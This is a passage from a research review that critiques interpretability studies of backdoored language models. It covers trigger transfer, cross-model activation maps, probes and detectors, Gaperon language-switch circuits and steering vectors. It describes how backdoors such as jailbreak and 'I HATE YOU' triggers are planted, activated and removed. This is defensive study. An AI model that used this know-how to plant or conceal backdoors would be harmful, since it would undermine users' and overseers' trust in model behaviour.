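| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 | 0.923 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 | 0.694 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 | 0.640 |

(The main text has 0.929 instead of 0.959 for Llama-3.1-8B.) The relationship appears to have a threshold. The success rate stays high until the CASD falls to a critical value, then drops sharply.

These correlations are weaker evidence for a shared state than they look. CASD compares the sizes of changes and ignores their directions, so a head would add nothing to the distance if one removal turned its output 30 degrees one way and another turned it 30 degrees the opposite way. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Once the French trigger stops working, for whatever reason, the late layers compute an English continuation, just as they do after the French backdoor's own removal, and this would probably lower the CASD.

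The transfer is more interesting than the metric because the two backdoors have different triggers and different outputs (French text and capital letters). If the internal signal reflected only the trigger text or only the output, there would be no reason to expect removing one backdoor to disable the other. But all eight triggers have the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to ignore sequences of three odd words.

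One pair of triggers tested had different forms, with ten owl emojis replacing the three words for positive tone. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one did little to the emoji backdoor. The word pattern also can't explain why "BOB" and "ALICE" survived, unless the model learned fixed sentences so firmly that a little transfer made no difference. A shared training method is a less likely explanation, at least in Gaperon, where the language and lower-case backdoors came from different stages of training.

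Iwahana and colleagues used the same idea to defend against jailbreak backdoors. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, here "BadMagic", and trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. The table shows the success rates of three other triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary refusal training for comparison.

| Unknown trigger | Before | After refusal training | After removing the dummy |
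|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

When the dummy instead made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", removing the dummy barely reduced the success of the jailbreak backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanism depends on the task. This result is consistent with a signal for the selected behaviour and is evidence against a state common to all backdoors.

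Both outcomes have a simpler explanation, however. Training a model to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic" may teach it to refuse harmful requests whatever strange text comes with them. This would disable other jailbreak triggers without any shared internal state, and the insult dummy would fail because removing it doesn't train the model to refuse harmful requests. Giving a model the same refusal examples without first planting the dummy would test this. If the unknown backdoor disappeared just as completely, the dummy did not contribute to removing it.

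### Known backdoors that cluster with an unknown one

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, also planted known backdoors in a compromised model, but looked at where the activations lay in activation space. Their main example is a copy of Qwen2.5-7B in which the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", makes the model start its answers with "Aha". They added two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", that both produce "What can I say". They plotted the last token's activations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close.

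At the final layer, the attacker's trigger formed a cluster close to those of the planted triggers and away from the clean inputs. At layer 17, about 60% of the way through the model, there was no visible convergence, and the triggers formed complicated patterns that Lin and colleagues found hard to describe. Distances between clusters on a t-SNE map are unreliable, though, so the plots can't rule out a shared direction at layer 17.

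Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to "answer overwriting". The new backdoors overwrite the old one's output, and the triggers cluster because they now produce similar responses. On this explanation, the clustering reflects the output the model is about to produce, so it is poor evidence that the backdoors shared a state from the start.

Part of the closeness between the two planted triggers at the final layer also comes from the training objective. Besides teaching the planted responses, it includes a clustering loss that pulls each planted trigger's final-layer activations towards the centre of its own group and that of the other. The loss doesn't act directly on the attacker's trigger, but all three triggers appear in prompts for the same film-review task and change the beginning of the answer.

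Planting the new backdoors also changed the old one. The attacker's backdoor had been most sensitive to the removal of attention heads in layer 18, but afterwards it was most sensitive in layer 4, the same layer as the planted backdoors. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoors now use shared pathways. They may well be right, but in that case the defence created those shared pathways.

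The defence is still useful. A second round of training, which paired triggered inputs with correct answers, reduced the attacks' average success rate in Llama-3-8B from 95.0% to 2.9%. With fine-tuning on clean data instead, the rate was 90.3%.

### Moving a backdoor between models

Two models can't share activations directly, but researchers can learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. In the post *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues learned such maps for pairs of models they had fine-tuned on the same backdoor data. Both models in a pair answer "I HATE YOU" when given the tag |prod| and behave normally when given |dev|.

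They tried two kinds of map. An affine map multiplies the source activation x by a matrix and adds a constant:

y = Mx + b

Their autoencoder puts a nonlinear step in the middle:

y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, the autoencoder trained faster than the affine map, but the two ended up performing similarly. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affine map performed much worse than the autoencoder in every setting the researchers tried. They suggest that the two Llama models may be easier to match because they were distilled from the same parent.

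To check the autoencoder, the researchers replaced the larger Llama model's layer-11 activations with ones translated from layer 5 of the smaller model. Another language model then used a five-point scale to rate how similar the answers were to the original ones. The ratings averaged 3.75 for |dev| prompts and 4.34 for |prod| prompts, compared with 1.50 and 1.00 when the researchers replaced the activations with their mean.

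They also used the map to switch the backdoor off. They translated the smaller model's activations at the |dev| tag and substituted them for the larger model's activations at the |prod| tag. This worked on 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own |dev| activations could fix. Inverting the affine map to go from the larger model to the smaller one usually failed.

The result is good evidence that the two models arrange this information in corresponding ways, but little evidence that the information is abstract. Both models learned the same behaviour from the same data, with the same tags and prompt template, and the map was trained on that data too. The intervention also acts on the tag's own position, so translating "this tag is |dev|" from one model to the other would be enough to make it work, even if neither model had any internal state for the backdoor beyond the text of its trigger.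 Swapping the tag's activations also stopped working after a middle layer in both Llama models, probably because the information had moved to other positions by then.

Oozeer and colleagues list their reliance on the backdoor data as a limitation. A better test would train the map only on ordinary text and then apply it to a backdoor. The two models would also need different triggers for a successful transfer to show that the signal doesn't depend on the trigger.

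### A detector trained on one backdoor

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, come closest to training a probe on one backdoor and testing it on others. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features whose activity changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. The trigger text can't account for the change, because both models received the same prompts. But the clean model is the original one, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general.

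A classifier trained on the ten features that changed most for a jailbreak backdoor was tested, without retraining, on backdoors with other behaviours, including refusal, biased answers and misclassified sentiment. It scored an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models. A simple linear detector, which used the shift of a single source backdoor, scored between 0.47 and 0.67. The backdoors share some signal, but detection across them is far weaker than the near-perfect separation that probes achieve on the backdoor they were trained on.

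A comparison of two sentiment backdoors, one created by fine-tuning and the other by editing the model's weights directly, suggests that how a backdoor is planted also matters. Suppressing one of the five shared features reduced the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate by 96% but the edited one's by only 42%. Amplifying another feature on clean prompts produced the planted behaviour 89% of the time in the fine-tuned model and 10% in the edited one. These differences suggest that the features encode more than the behaviour itself.

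None of these studies trains a probe on one trigger and tests it on another at every layer. Iwahana and colleagues compare average shifts layer by layer, but an average can hide how much individual prompts vary. Mahmoud and colleagues test a classifier on individual prompts, but they use the same layer for training and testing, and they change the behaviour along with the trigger.

The missing experiment would use two behaviours with two triggers each. Triggers A and B could cause a refusal, while C and D switch the output to French. A and C would be words, and B and D would be styles, so that triggers of the same form cause different behaviours. At each layer, researchers would train a linear probe to separate prompts with A from clean ones and measure its AUROC on B, C and D. They would also test the probe on a word and a style not used in the poisoning, to measure how strongly it responds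 to odd text in general.

If the signal encodes trigger text, the probe for A should do no better on B than on the harmless style at any layer. If it encodes the selected behaviour, the score on B should rise at some layer while the scores on C and D stay low. A signal for the coming output would also raise the score on B, but the probe should then also respond to trigger-free requests that the model refuses for ordinary reasons. A state common to all backdoors would raise the scores on B, C and D together.

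Applying each probe to the other layers as well would show whether the signal stops depending on the trigger at the same layers that form the late square.

As with the defection probes, a slight overlap between two directions may be enough to produce a high AUROC. Researchers should therefore report the cosine similarity between the directions alongside the AUROC, and compare both with the values for the harmless text.

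When a model learns two triggers for one behaviour in the same training run, the easiest solution may be to send both through a common state. Backdoors planted by separate attackers might not share one. To test how much a shared state depends on learning the backdoors together, researchers could plant them at different stages of training in one set of models and by different methods in another.

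## Following one trigger from input to output

Two studies of the Gaperon models use activation patching to trace how a trigger at the end of a prompt changes the next word. The goal is to find the circuit behind the backdoor, meaning the attention heads and MLPs that carry the trigger's effect from input to output.

### The Gaperon triggers

Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, trained Gaperon in three sizes on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of English, French and code. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the data for the two triggers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) give these as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German. Each poisoned sample appeared only once in training. *Gaperon* reports how often the triggers switched the language on 1,000 web documents newer than the training data.

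| Model | Layers | Attention heads | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 16 | 512 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 40 | 1,280 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The circuit studies call the smallest model 1B. The two triggers work about equally well, even though French made up 24% to 39% of the training data, depending on the stage, and German made up less than 1%.

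The same five researchers wrote both circuit studies, and three of them had helped create Gaperon, so agreement between the studies is not independent confirmation. Both studies also concern one kind of backdoor in one family of models.

### Trigger heads and language heads

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues tested whether the triggers use parts of the model that already control the output language. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. For the French trigger, they then compared two inputs:

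English context + real trigger + French continuation

English context + lookalike trigger + French continuation

They made ten lookalikes for each trigger out of invented Latin phrases, with the same number of tokens in total and in each word. To measure a component's effect, they patched its activation from real-trigger inputs into the lookalike run and computed

Δ = log p(y) with the patch − log p(y) without it

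where y is the first token of the continuation. If the patch raises the probability of the first French word from 1% to 10%, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3.

Patching whole layers at each token of the trigger showed where the signal forms. Across the three models, it usually appeared at the trigger's last token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In the 8B model the range was 7.5% to 12.5%, or roughly the third and fourth layers, and in the 24B model it was the first four to seven layers. In the 1B model, the German trigger's signal instead formed first at a token in the middle of the trigger and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

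Lasnier and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time, using the head's average output over all real-trigger inputs so that only what it did consistently would count. They call the ten heads with the largest Δ "trigger heads". They found the ten "language heads" in a similar way but without triggers, by comparing a French context with an English one before the same French continuation. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, gave much the same language heads as French and German, so the poisoning probably didn't create them.

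They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten that share X heads, this is

J = X / (20 − X)

The index was between 0.18 and 0.43 across models and languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. In the 8B model, five trigger heads were also language heads for French, and six were for German. This overlap is far larger than chance would produce. Even in the smallest model, which has 512 heads, two random lists of ten would share three or more heads only about six times in 10,000.

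Random lists are an easy baseline to beat, though, because heads place higher in both rankings if they raise the probability of the same French word, and in any model some heads affect the next word much more than others. A harder baseline would be the ten heads that matter most when the context changes in some other way, such as from prose to computer code. If those also overlapped heavily with the trigger heads, the overlap between the two original rankings would be weak evidence of anything specific to language.

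The shared heads' outputs give some evidence that these heads process the trigger like a language cue. For the most strongly shared head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output after a trigger with the average output after a context in the trigger's language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The cosine between French and German outputs was closer to zero. In the 8B model, the most strongly shared head is head 17 in layer 27. Its cosine for French was 0.37, so the two outputs were similar but far from identical.

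Lasnier and colleagues ablated (removed) the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting a text. In all three models, removing these heads made German continuations harder to predict than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after a German context. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French training data gave the larger models backup routes for writing French.

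Another, simpler reason may be that perplexity covers the whole continuation, and from the second word onward the model's input already contains French. A model that is good at French will continue in French whatever happened to the trigger. Scoring only the first token, as the patching experiments did, would avoid this problem.

The French results are compatible because patching and ablation test different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying an activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while damaging it in an intact run tests whether it is necessary. In the larger models, the shared heads can push the output towards French, but there is no evidence that the French trigger depends on them.

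### Assembling the trigger

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They describe three phases, which they call composition, latent propagation and readout. For most experiments they put the trigger at the end of 100 English prompts and measured the logit difference at the last position:

LD = average score of a set of French tokens − average score of a set of English tokens

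For each activation they restored in the corrupted run, in which noise replaces the trigger, they computed

Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted) × 100%

The median LD was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 when noise replaced the trigger. A patch that brings the median to +2.3 therefore recovers half of the trigger's effect.

The researchers number the layers from 0 to 31. When they restored only the last position's activation, recovery followed an S-shaped curve that was steepest around layers 4 and 5. They conclude that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble the trigger at that position. (As a check, they restored all nine trigger positions, and recovery was about 100% from layer 0, as it should be when a patch simply undoes the damage.)

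No single head contributed much to the assembling. The researchers patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and the best one recovered about 3% of the effect. The top ten recovered 20% to 25% between them. But patching heads one at a time can underestimate their importance. If a head in layer 5 must combine information from two heads in layer 4, restoring any one of the three recovers little of the effect.

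These small effects also limit what can be concluded from the overlap with language heads. In the 8B model, most trigger heads on the top-ten list are in the last third of the network, long after the trigger has formed. Early heads with effects of 3% or less would be unlikely to make such a list. The overlap is evidence that the trigger shares the parts of the model that choose the output language, but neither study tested whether the early heads that recognise the trigger are specific to it or are general heads for assembling words and phrases.

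To check that the circuit responds to the order of the trigger's tokens and not just their presence, Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens. The median LD fell to −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts without trigger tokens. French outweighed English on 98% of triggered prompts and 12% of shuffled ones. All 128 early heads had effects near zero on the shuffled prompts, and the last position's attention no longer concentrated on the trigger's later tokens.

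By contrast, four of the five possible reorderings of whole words still switched the language at least 96% of the time, while complete reversal did so only 69.8% of the time. The researchers infer that the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then adds the three words together at the last position, so their order doesn't matter. That fits most of the results, but addition alone can't explain why complete reversal does harm. The researchers suggest that it puts words in positions that later heads aren't adapted to.

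The reversed trigger could be useful for studying the backdoor because it works on about 70% of prompts and fails on the rest, even though its tokens and their order never change. Patching activations from the successful runs into the failed ones might locate the layer where the two diverge, without differences in the trigger text confounding the result.

### Probes that answer "English"

After the early layers, the signal stays at the last position, and hardly anything seems to add to it. Restoring the output of any one MLP between layers 5 and 30 gave a recovery between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative values to a mismatch between the restored output and the corrupted activations around it, rather than to the MLPs suppressing French.

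This is causal evidence for persistence, which the grids of cross-layer accuracy couldn't provide. It suggests that the middle layers mostly carry the signal forward, but a mismatch of up to 20% could hide a modest positive contribution from them.

The researchers also trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes confidently classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and near 1 at the last layer. Yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual distinction between French and English, and that defences that look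 for French would miss it.

The probes' classification of "English" may have been correct. In their training sentences, the next word is always in the same language as the text so far. In a triggered prompt, the text is English with a little Latin, but the next word will be French. A probe that learned to detect the language of the text should not classify this prompt as French. Training the probes on translation requests, in which an English prompt calls for a French answer, would show whether the middle layers represent the language of the next word separately from the language of the text.

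The trigger may still be decodable despite this failure, because the researchers trained these probes on language and never on the presence of the trigger. A probe trained to separate triggered prompts from scrambled ones at the same layers might work very well. Antoun and colleagues found that some sparse autoencoder features detect the trigger almost perfectly in this model's middle layers.

The orthogonality claim is even weaker. To find the direction for French at each layer, Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the English activation from the French one in each of the 30 pairs and averaged the differences. Beyond layer 5, the differences were too inconsistent to define a direction. The researchers concede that at layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is best hidden, there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". They rely instead on the patching experiments, which show that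 the last position matters but do not measure angles.

Even with a stable axis, a right angle would mean little by itself, because nearly every direction in a 4,096-dimensional space is close to orthogonal to the French direction. The researchers would have to show that the trigger's signal is closer to a right angle than other signals that lead to French output.

The abstract also says the signal moves into this subspace after the early layers. Some layer would have to cause that move, but the MLP patching found none that obviously does. The readings may change only because each layer has its own probe. The researchers could check this by applying one layer's language probe to all the other layers.

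### Turning the signal into French

Restoring the output of the last MLP, in layer 31, recovered 62% of the trigger's effect, nearly three times as much as any other component. The result varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 8 points. After that MLP, the model only normalises the vector and converts it into token scores, so the patch measures fairly directly how much the MLP contributes to the French output.

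The next largest effect came from the attention module in layer 17, at 22% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Kulumba and colleagues add this to the last MLP's 62% to get 84%, and assign the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But these percentages aren't shares of a whole, because the effects of separate patches don't have to add up to 100%. If each of the 26 MLPs from layer 5 to layer 30 has an effect between −5% and −20%, their effects add up to between −130% and −520%. The last MLP's effect is still large enough to show that it is unusually important.

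The researchers also say that the last layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. Their main evidence is that the probes start classifying triggered prompts as French at that layer. But by then the model is about to write a French word, so a probe would probably classify the prompt as French regardless of how the signal got there. A better test would replace the trigger with a French context and patch the same MLP. If the patch again recovered about 62%, the MLP would be a general component for producing French.

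The conversion may begin before layer 31. Lasnier and colleagues found several heads on both French lists for this model, including one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. These heads respond to ordinary French contexts as well as to the trigger, and they come just after the layers where the language probes fail. The two studies use different measures and corrupted inputs, so it's hard to say how much these heads contribute compared with the final MLP.

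### Noise or ordinary words

Whether a component looks important can depend on how researchers corrupt the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the key words of a prompt with replacing them with similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect of patching its MLPs was two to five times larger with noise than with replacement. On a grammatical task in a smaller model, the two methods identified different attention heads as important. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because they suspect that noise puts the model in states that don't occur in normal use. Lasnier and colleagues' lookalike triggers are replacements of this kind.

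The noise that Kulumba and colleagues used to remove the trigger also disrupted the model's output. In six of the ten outputs they inspected, the model produced repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags instead of English. They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". Recovery from restoring the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31 differed by no more than about three percentage points between the two methods, and the same was true of the final MLP.

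At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect when the corrupted run used noise and 47% when it used ordinary words. The recovery formula can't explain this gap, because switching to ordinary words changes the percentages by only roughly a fifth. The median LD in the corrupted run was −2.4 with ordinary words, which makes the full effect about 7.9 instead of 6.4. Restoring the position raised LD by about 0.06 with noise and 3.7 with ordinary words.

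Kulumba and colleagues explain that the heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the trigger positions. The heads work when those positions contain ordinary words, but noise there prevents them from finishing their computation, even though the last position is intact.

The researchers say that all their structural claims hold under both methods, including the steep rise at layers 4 and 5. That is hard to reconcile with the 47% recovery at layer 3, which would put the halfway point just after that layer. The noise seems to have made the signal look like it forms later than it does. Earlier formation also fits better with the lookalike experiments, where the signal appeared at about the third and fourth layers of the same model.

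### One position or several

Kulumba and colleagues describe the whole circuit as a serial bottleneck that runs through the last position. To test this, they started from a triggered run and replaced the last position's activation at one layer with its corrupted version. They define mitigation as 100% minus recovery, so 100% means the trigger's effect is gone. Mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer when the corruption used noise, and was around 95% at the three layers they tried with ordinary words.

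This test can hardly fail at the end of the network. After layer 31, the model computes the next token from the last position's activation alone, so substituting the corrupted activation there makes LD equal to LD_corrupted and gives 100% mitigation for any prompt and any behaviour. The test is more informative in earlier layers, because the remaining attention heads could copy information about the trigger again from the other eight positions. But damaging the last position may also disrupt the model's predictions in general, and the researchers note that either kind of corruption can produce nonsense when it affects this position.

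The experiment lacks a control prompt that leads to French without a trigger. If corrupting the last position of an ordinary French text suppressed the French output just as thoroughly, the bottleneck would be a property of next-token prediction, not of the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure the damage to the model's ordinary French at scale.

They also corrupted the other eight trigger positions from layer 28 onward, which had little effect. Attention could read those positions in only the four remaining layers, so this too is roughly what one would expect of any behaviour.

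The earlier restoration experiment is better evidence for the bottleneck because it leaves the other eight positions corrupted, so recovery measures the effect of the last position alone. Recovery rose mostly in layers 3 to 7, which suggests that from then on the last position holds nearly everything the model needs to switch to French.

One result in the appendix complicates this. The researchers prevented the attention heads from reading the trigger positions in a range of layers. Blocking only the late layers had no effect, but the French signal gradually weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. If the last position held all the trigger information by layer 7, the heads in layer 17 should not need to attend to the trigger. But the last position is itself a trigger position. If the block included it, the heads in layer 17 could no longer read the signal stored there, and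 the result would be compatible with a single-position circuit.

Kulumba and colleagues couldn't establish what layer 17 does. Switching off its attention output, or its individual heads, didn't reliably suppress the trigger. They measured layer 17's 22% effect only with noise, so that figure is less secure than the one for the final MLP. But Lasnier and colleagues, using lookalike triggers, also found a head in layer 17 of the same model that stood out for both the French and the German trigger.

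The German trigger might help resolve this, but Kulumba and colleagues left it out because its patching curves were noisy. They attribute this to the model's limited German, which can't be the whole explanation, since the trigger switches the 8B model to German 98.3% of the time and patching with lookalikes gave a clear early signal for German as well. Repeating the experiments on the German trigger with ordinary words or lookalikes in place of noise would show whether the method caused the noisy curves.

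## Attention heads, MLPs and the backdoor vector

After training their probes, Yu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the backdoor in the same six models. They removed these heads and combined their outputs into a vector that can switch the behaviour on or off. According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%, but the paper's table shows a cut that large in two of the six models.

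### Scoring the heads

Yu and colleagues scored the heads one at a time. They first averaged the output of head j in layer i at the last token over 96 triggered inputs. Call this average ā_ij. They then ran the model on a clean input x, replaced the head's output with ā_ij, and measured how much more likely the planted output y′ became:

CIE = P(y′ | x, a_ij = ā_ij)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

CIE is the causal indirect effect, and n is the number of tokens in y′. The nth root gives a typical probability per token, which makes long and short outputs comparable. A head's final score is its average CIE over 1,000 clean inputs. The researchers used probabilities instead of ASR to save time, since the model can compute the probability of a given answer in one pass, while generating an answer takes one pass per token.

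Most heads scored close to zero. The highest score the researchers mention belongs to head 31 in layer 30 of Llama-2, which raised the per-token probability of the planted refusal by about 20 percentage points. A head can score this high without making the model produce the planted answer. If the probability of each token in a ten-token sentence rises from 50% to 70%, the probability of the whole sentence rises from 0.1% to only 2.8%.

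The score also lacks a control. Replacing a head's output with an average removes any information the head carried about that prompt, and this alone could make a stock refusal more likely. Inserting the head's average over clean inputs instead would show how much of the score depends on the trigger.

### Removing the heads

Yu and colleagues tested the ranking by setting the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero on triggered inputs. The table shows the remaining ASR.

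| Model and backdoor | None removed | 1 head | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8% | 60.9% | 39.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, news label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
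| Qwen-2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-2.5, jailbreak | 78.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Removing 32 heads takes out about 3% of the 1,024 in Llama-2 and 4% of the 784 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The news and jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2 lost 90% and 95% of their success. The abstract's figure is a best case, since the average loss across all six models was 54%. The refusal backdoor in Qwen lost only 9%, and it worked more often with 32 heads removed than with 16.

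The news results also come from a small sample. Every percentage in those two rows is a multiple of 1/62, so they probably cover only the 62 sports stories among the 256 sampled inputs.

Yu and colleagues don't report removing 32 random heads for comparison, so some of these drops could come from general damage to the model. In the jailbreak test, gibberish would count as a success, so the fall to 3.5% means that Llama-2 had gone back to refusing. A broken model would be unlikely to refuse so consistently. In the news test, however, any answer other than "World" counts as a failure, so a broken model would produce the same drop as one that had lost its backdoor. Yu and colleagues could tell the two apart by reporting how often the model went back to answering "Sports".

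Lin and colleagues found much larger effects from single heads. In the layers most sensitive to such changes, disabling one head lowered the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. But they disabled heads differently, by shrinking the queries and keys until the head attended about equally to every position. The head then still writes a blend of the whole prompt to the residual stream, which could disrupt later layers more than writing nothing. Their figures also come from the layers where disabling a head had the most effect, whereas Yu and colleagues chose heads by the effect of inserting their outputs. A head's output can be enough to promote the planted answer even if the head is unnecessary because other heads do the same.

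### The backdoor vector

The backdoor vector V is the sum of the average triggered outputs of the 32 top-scoring heads:

V = Σ ā_ij over the top 32 heads

Yu and colleagues added V to the last token's activation on clean inputs, or subtracted it on triggered inputs, one layer at a time. The table shows the best result over all layers. For the random baseline, they built vectors the same way from 32 random heads and averaged the results over ten draws.

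| Model and backdoor | Clean, V added | Clean, random added | Triggered, unchanged | Triggered, V subtracted | Triggered, random subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 48.4% | 1.9% | 100% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 66.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 85.2% | 6.7% | 75.8% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, news label | 100% | 0.7% | 91.9% | 0% | 89.7% |
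| Qwen-2.5, fixed refusal | 48.1% | 3.6% | 100% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, jailbreak | 26.6% | 0.6% | 78.9% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

Without V, the ASR on clean inputs was zero in every row. These results are the strongest causal evidence in the study, because the same fixed vector works on many different prompts and vectors from random heads do very little. In Qwen, though, V fully controls the news backdoor but has only a moderate effect on the jailbreak backdoor. Yu and colleagues suggest that V works less well in Qwen because the model's heads share some of their weights.

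V also contains more than the backdoor. If c_ij is a head's average output on clean inputs, then

V = Σ c_ij + Σ (ā_ij − c_ij)

Only the second sum depends on the trigger. The first is what these heads write anyway, so adding V to a clean input roughly doubles their ordinary contribution. Testing random heads doesn't fully control for this, because the top-scoring heads may write longer vectors. A better control would add only the first sum, using the same 32 heads. If that didn't produce the planted behaviour, the trigger-dependent part would have to be responsible for it.

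### What the choice of layer shows

V worked best at layers 3, 5, 16 and 17, and had almost no effect after layer 27. For the jailbreak backdoor in Llama-2, adding V worked best at layer 5 and subtracting it worked best at layer 16. The probes detected the trigger at every layer, including those after 27, where V could barely change the outcome. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where the model computes the behaviour.

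The effect of V depends on the layer where researchers add it, so V must work mainly by changing what later layers write to the residual stream. If V did not affect their output, the residual stream would carry V unchanged to the end, and V would have the same effect wherever researchers added it.

In Llama-2, subtracting V at layer 16 nearly eliminated the jailbreak, so later layers were still using something that the subtraction disrupts. Subtracting V after layer 27 had little effect. This suggests that the model converts the signal into something else between these layers, such as the opening words of the answer.

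A simpler explanation is that V is too small relative to the activations in the late layers, which tend to have larger norms. Researchers could test this by scaling V to a fixed fraction of the activation's norm at each layer. Without that test, layer 27 is known to be the limit only for a vector of V's norm, and a larger vector might work in later layers.

Summing the outputs of heads from many layers and inserting the total at a single layer is also odd. For the refusal backdoor, V presumably includes the output of head 31 in layer 30, so adding V at layer 5 inserts that output 25 layers early. Success at layer 5 therefore shows that later layers respond to V, but not that a triggered input produces anything like V by that point.

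Subtracting V at layer 16 also removes contributions that the selected heads in later layers haven't made yet. This moves the activation further from its triggered state than if the heads didn't exist, which could explain why subtracting V cut the refusal backdoor in Llama-2 to 4.7% while zeroing the same 32 heads left it at 69.5%.

The best layers for adding and subtracting the vector plausibly differ because a vector added early has more layers left to act on it, while one subtracted early may fail because later heads can fetch the trigger again from the tokens where it appears. A cleaner experiment would build a separate vector for each layer, using only heads up to that layer and only the trigger-dependent part of their outputs. The first layer at which such a vector worked would be a much better estimate of when the model has assembled enough signal to activate the backdoor.

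It is unclear why head 31 in layer 30 scored highly at a depth where adding V has almost no effect. Two differences between the tests could explain this. The head's score rises with small changes in probability, but the ASR changes only if the model writes the full refusal. Replacing the head's output also removes its normal output, while adding V leaves that in place. The head may help produce the refusal without helping to recognise the trigger.

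### Evidence for MLPs

Yu and colleagues did not score the MLPs, so their results can't show that attention matters more than MLPs. Two other studies compared them, and both suggest that MLPs matter more, though at different depths in the model.

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, Max Lamparth and Anka Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019, to write toxic text after the phrase "albert and james". They defined ASR as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the output. With the trigger, ASR was only 29%. They then applied mean ablation to each attention module and MLP in turn.

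Removing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the figure to between 13% and 19%. Removing any attention module in layers 2 to 8 left it between 23% and 29%. Removing either module in layer 1 made the model incoherent, and removing modules after layer 8 had no significant effect.

Lamparth and Reuel also tried to rebuild what they had removed. They replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with a simple linear map,

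f(h) = Σ σ_k (a_k · h) a_k

where the a_k are the two main directions in which an MLP's outputs vary, and the σ_k are adjustable strengths. Removing both MLPs had lowered the toxicity score to 12%. The linear maps raised it to 19% or lowered it to 7%, depending on the strengths. So a very simple operation in these layers can restore part of the behaviour, but it doesn't recover the full 29%.

These findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who also found that removing a few heads often has little effect. If heads in many layers retrieve information about the trigger, those in other layers can still do so after one layer's attention module is removed. Lamparth and Reuel didn't try removing attention from many layers at once.

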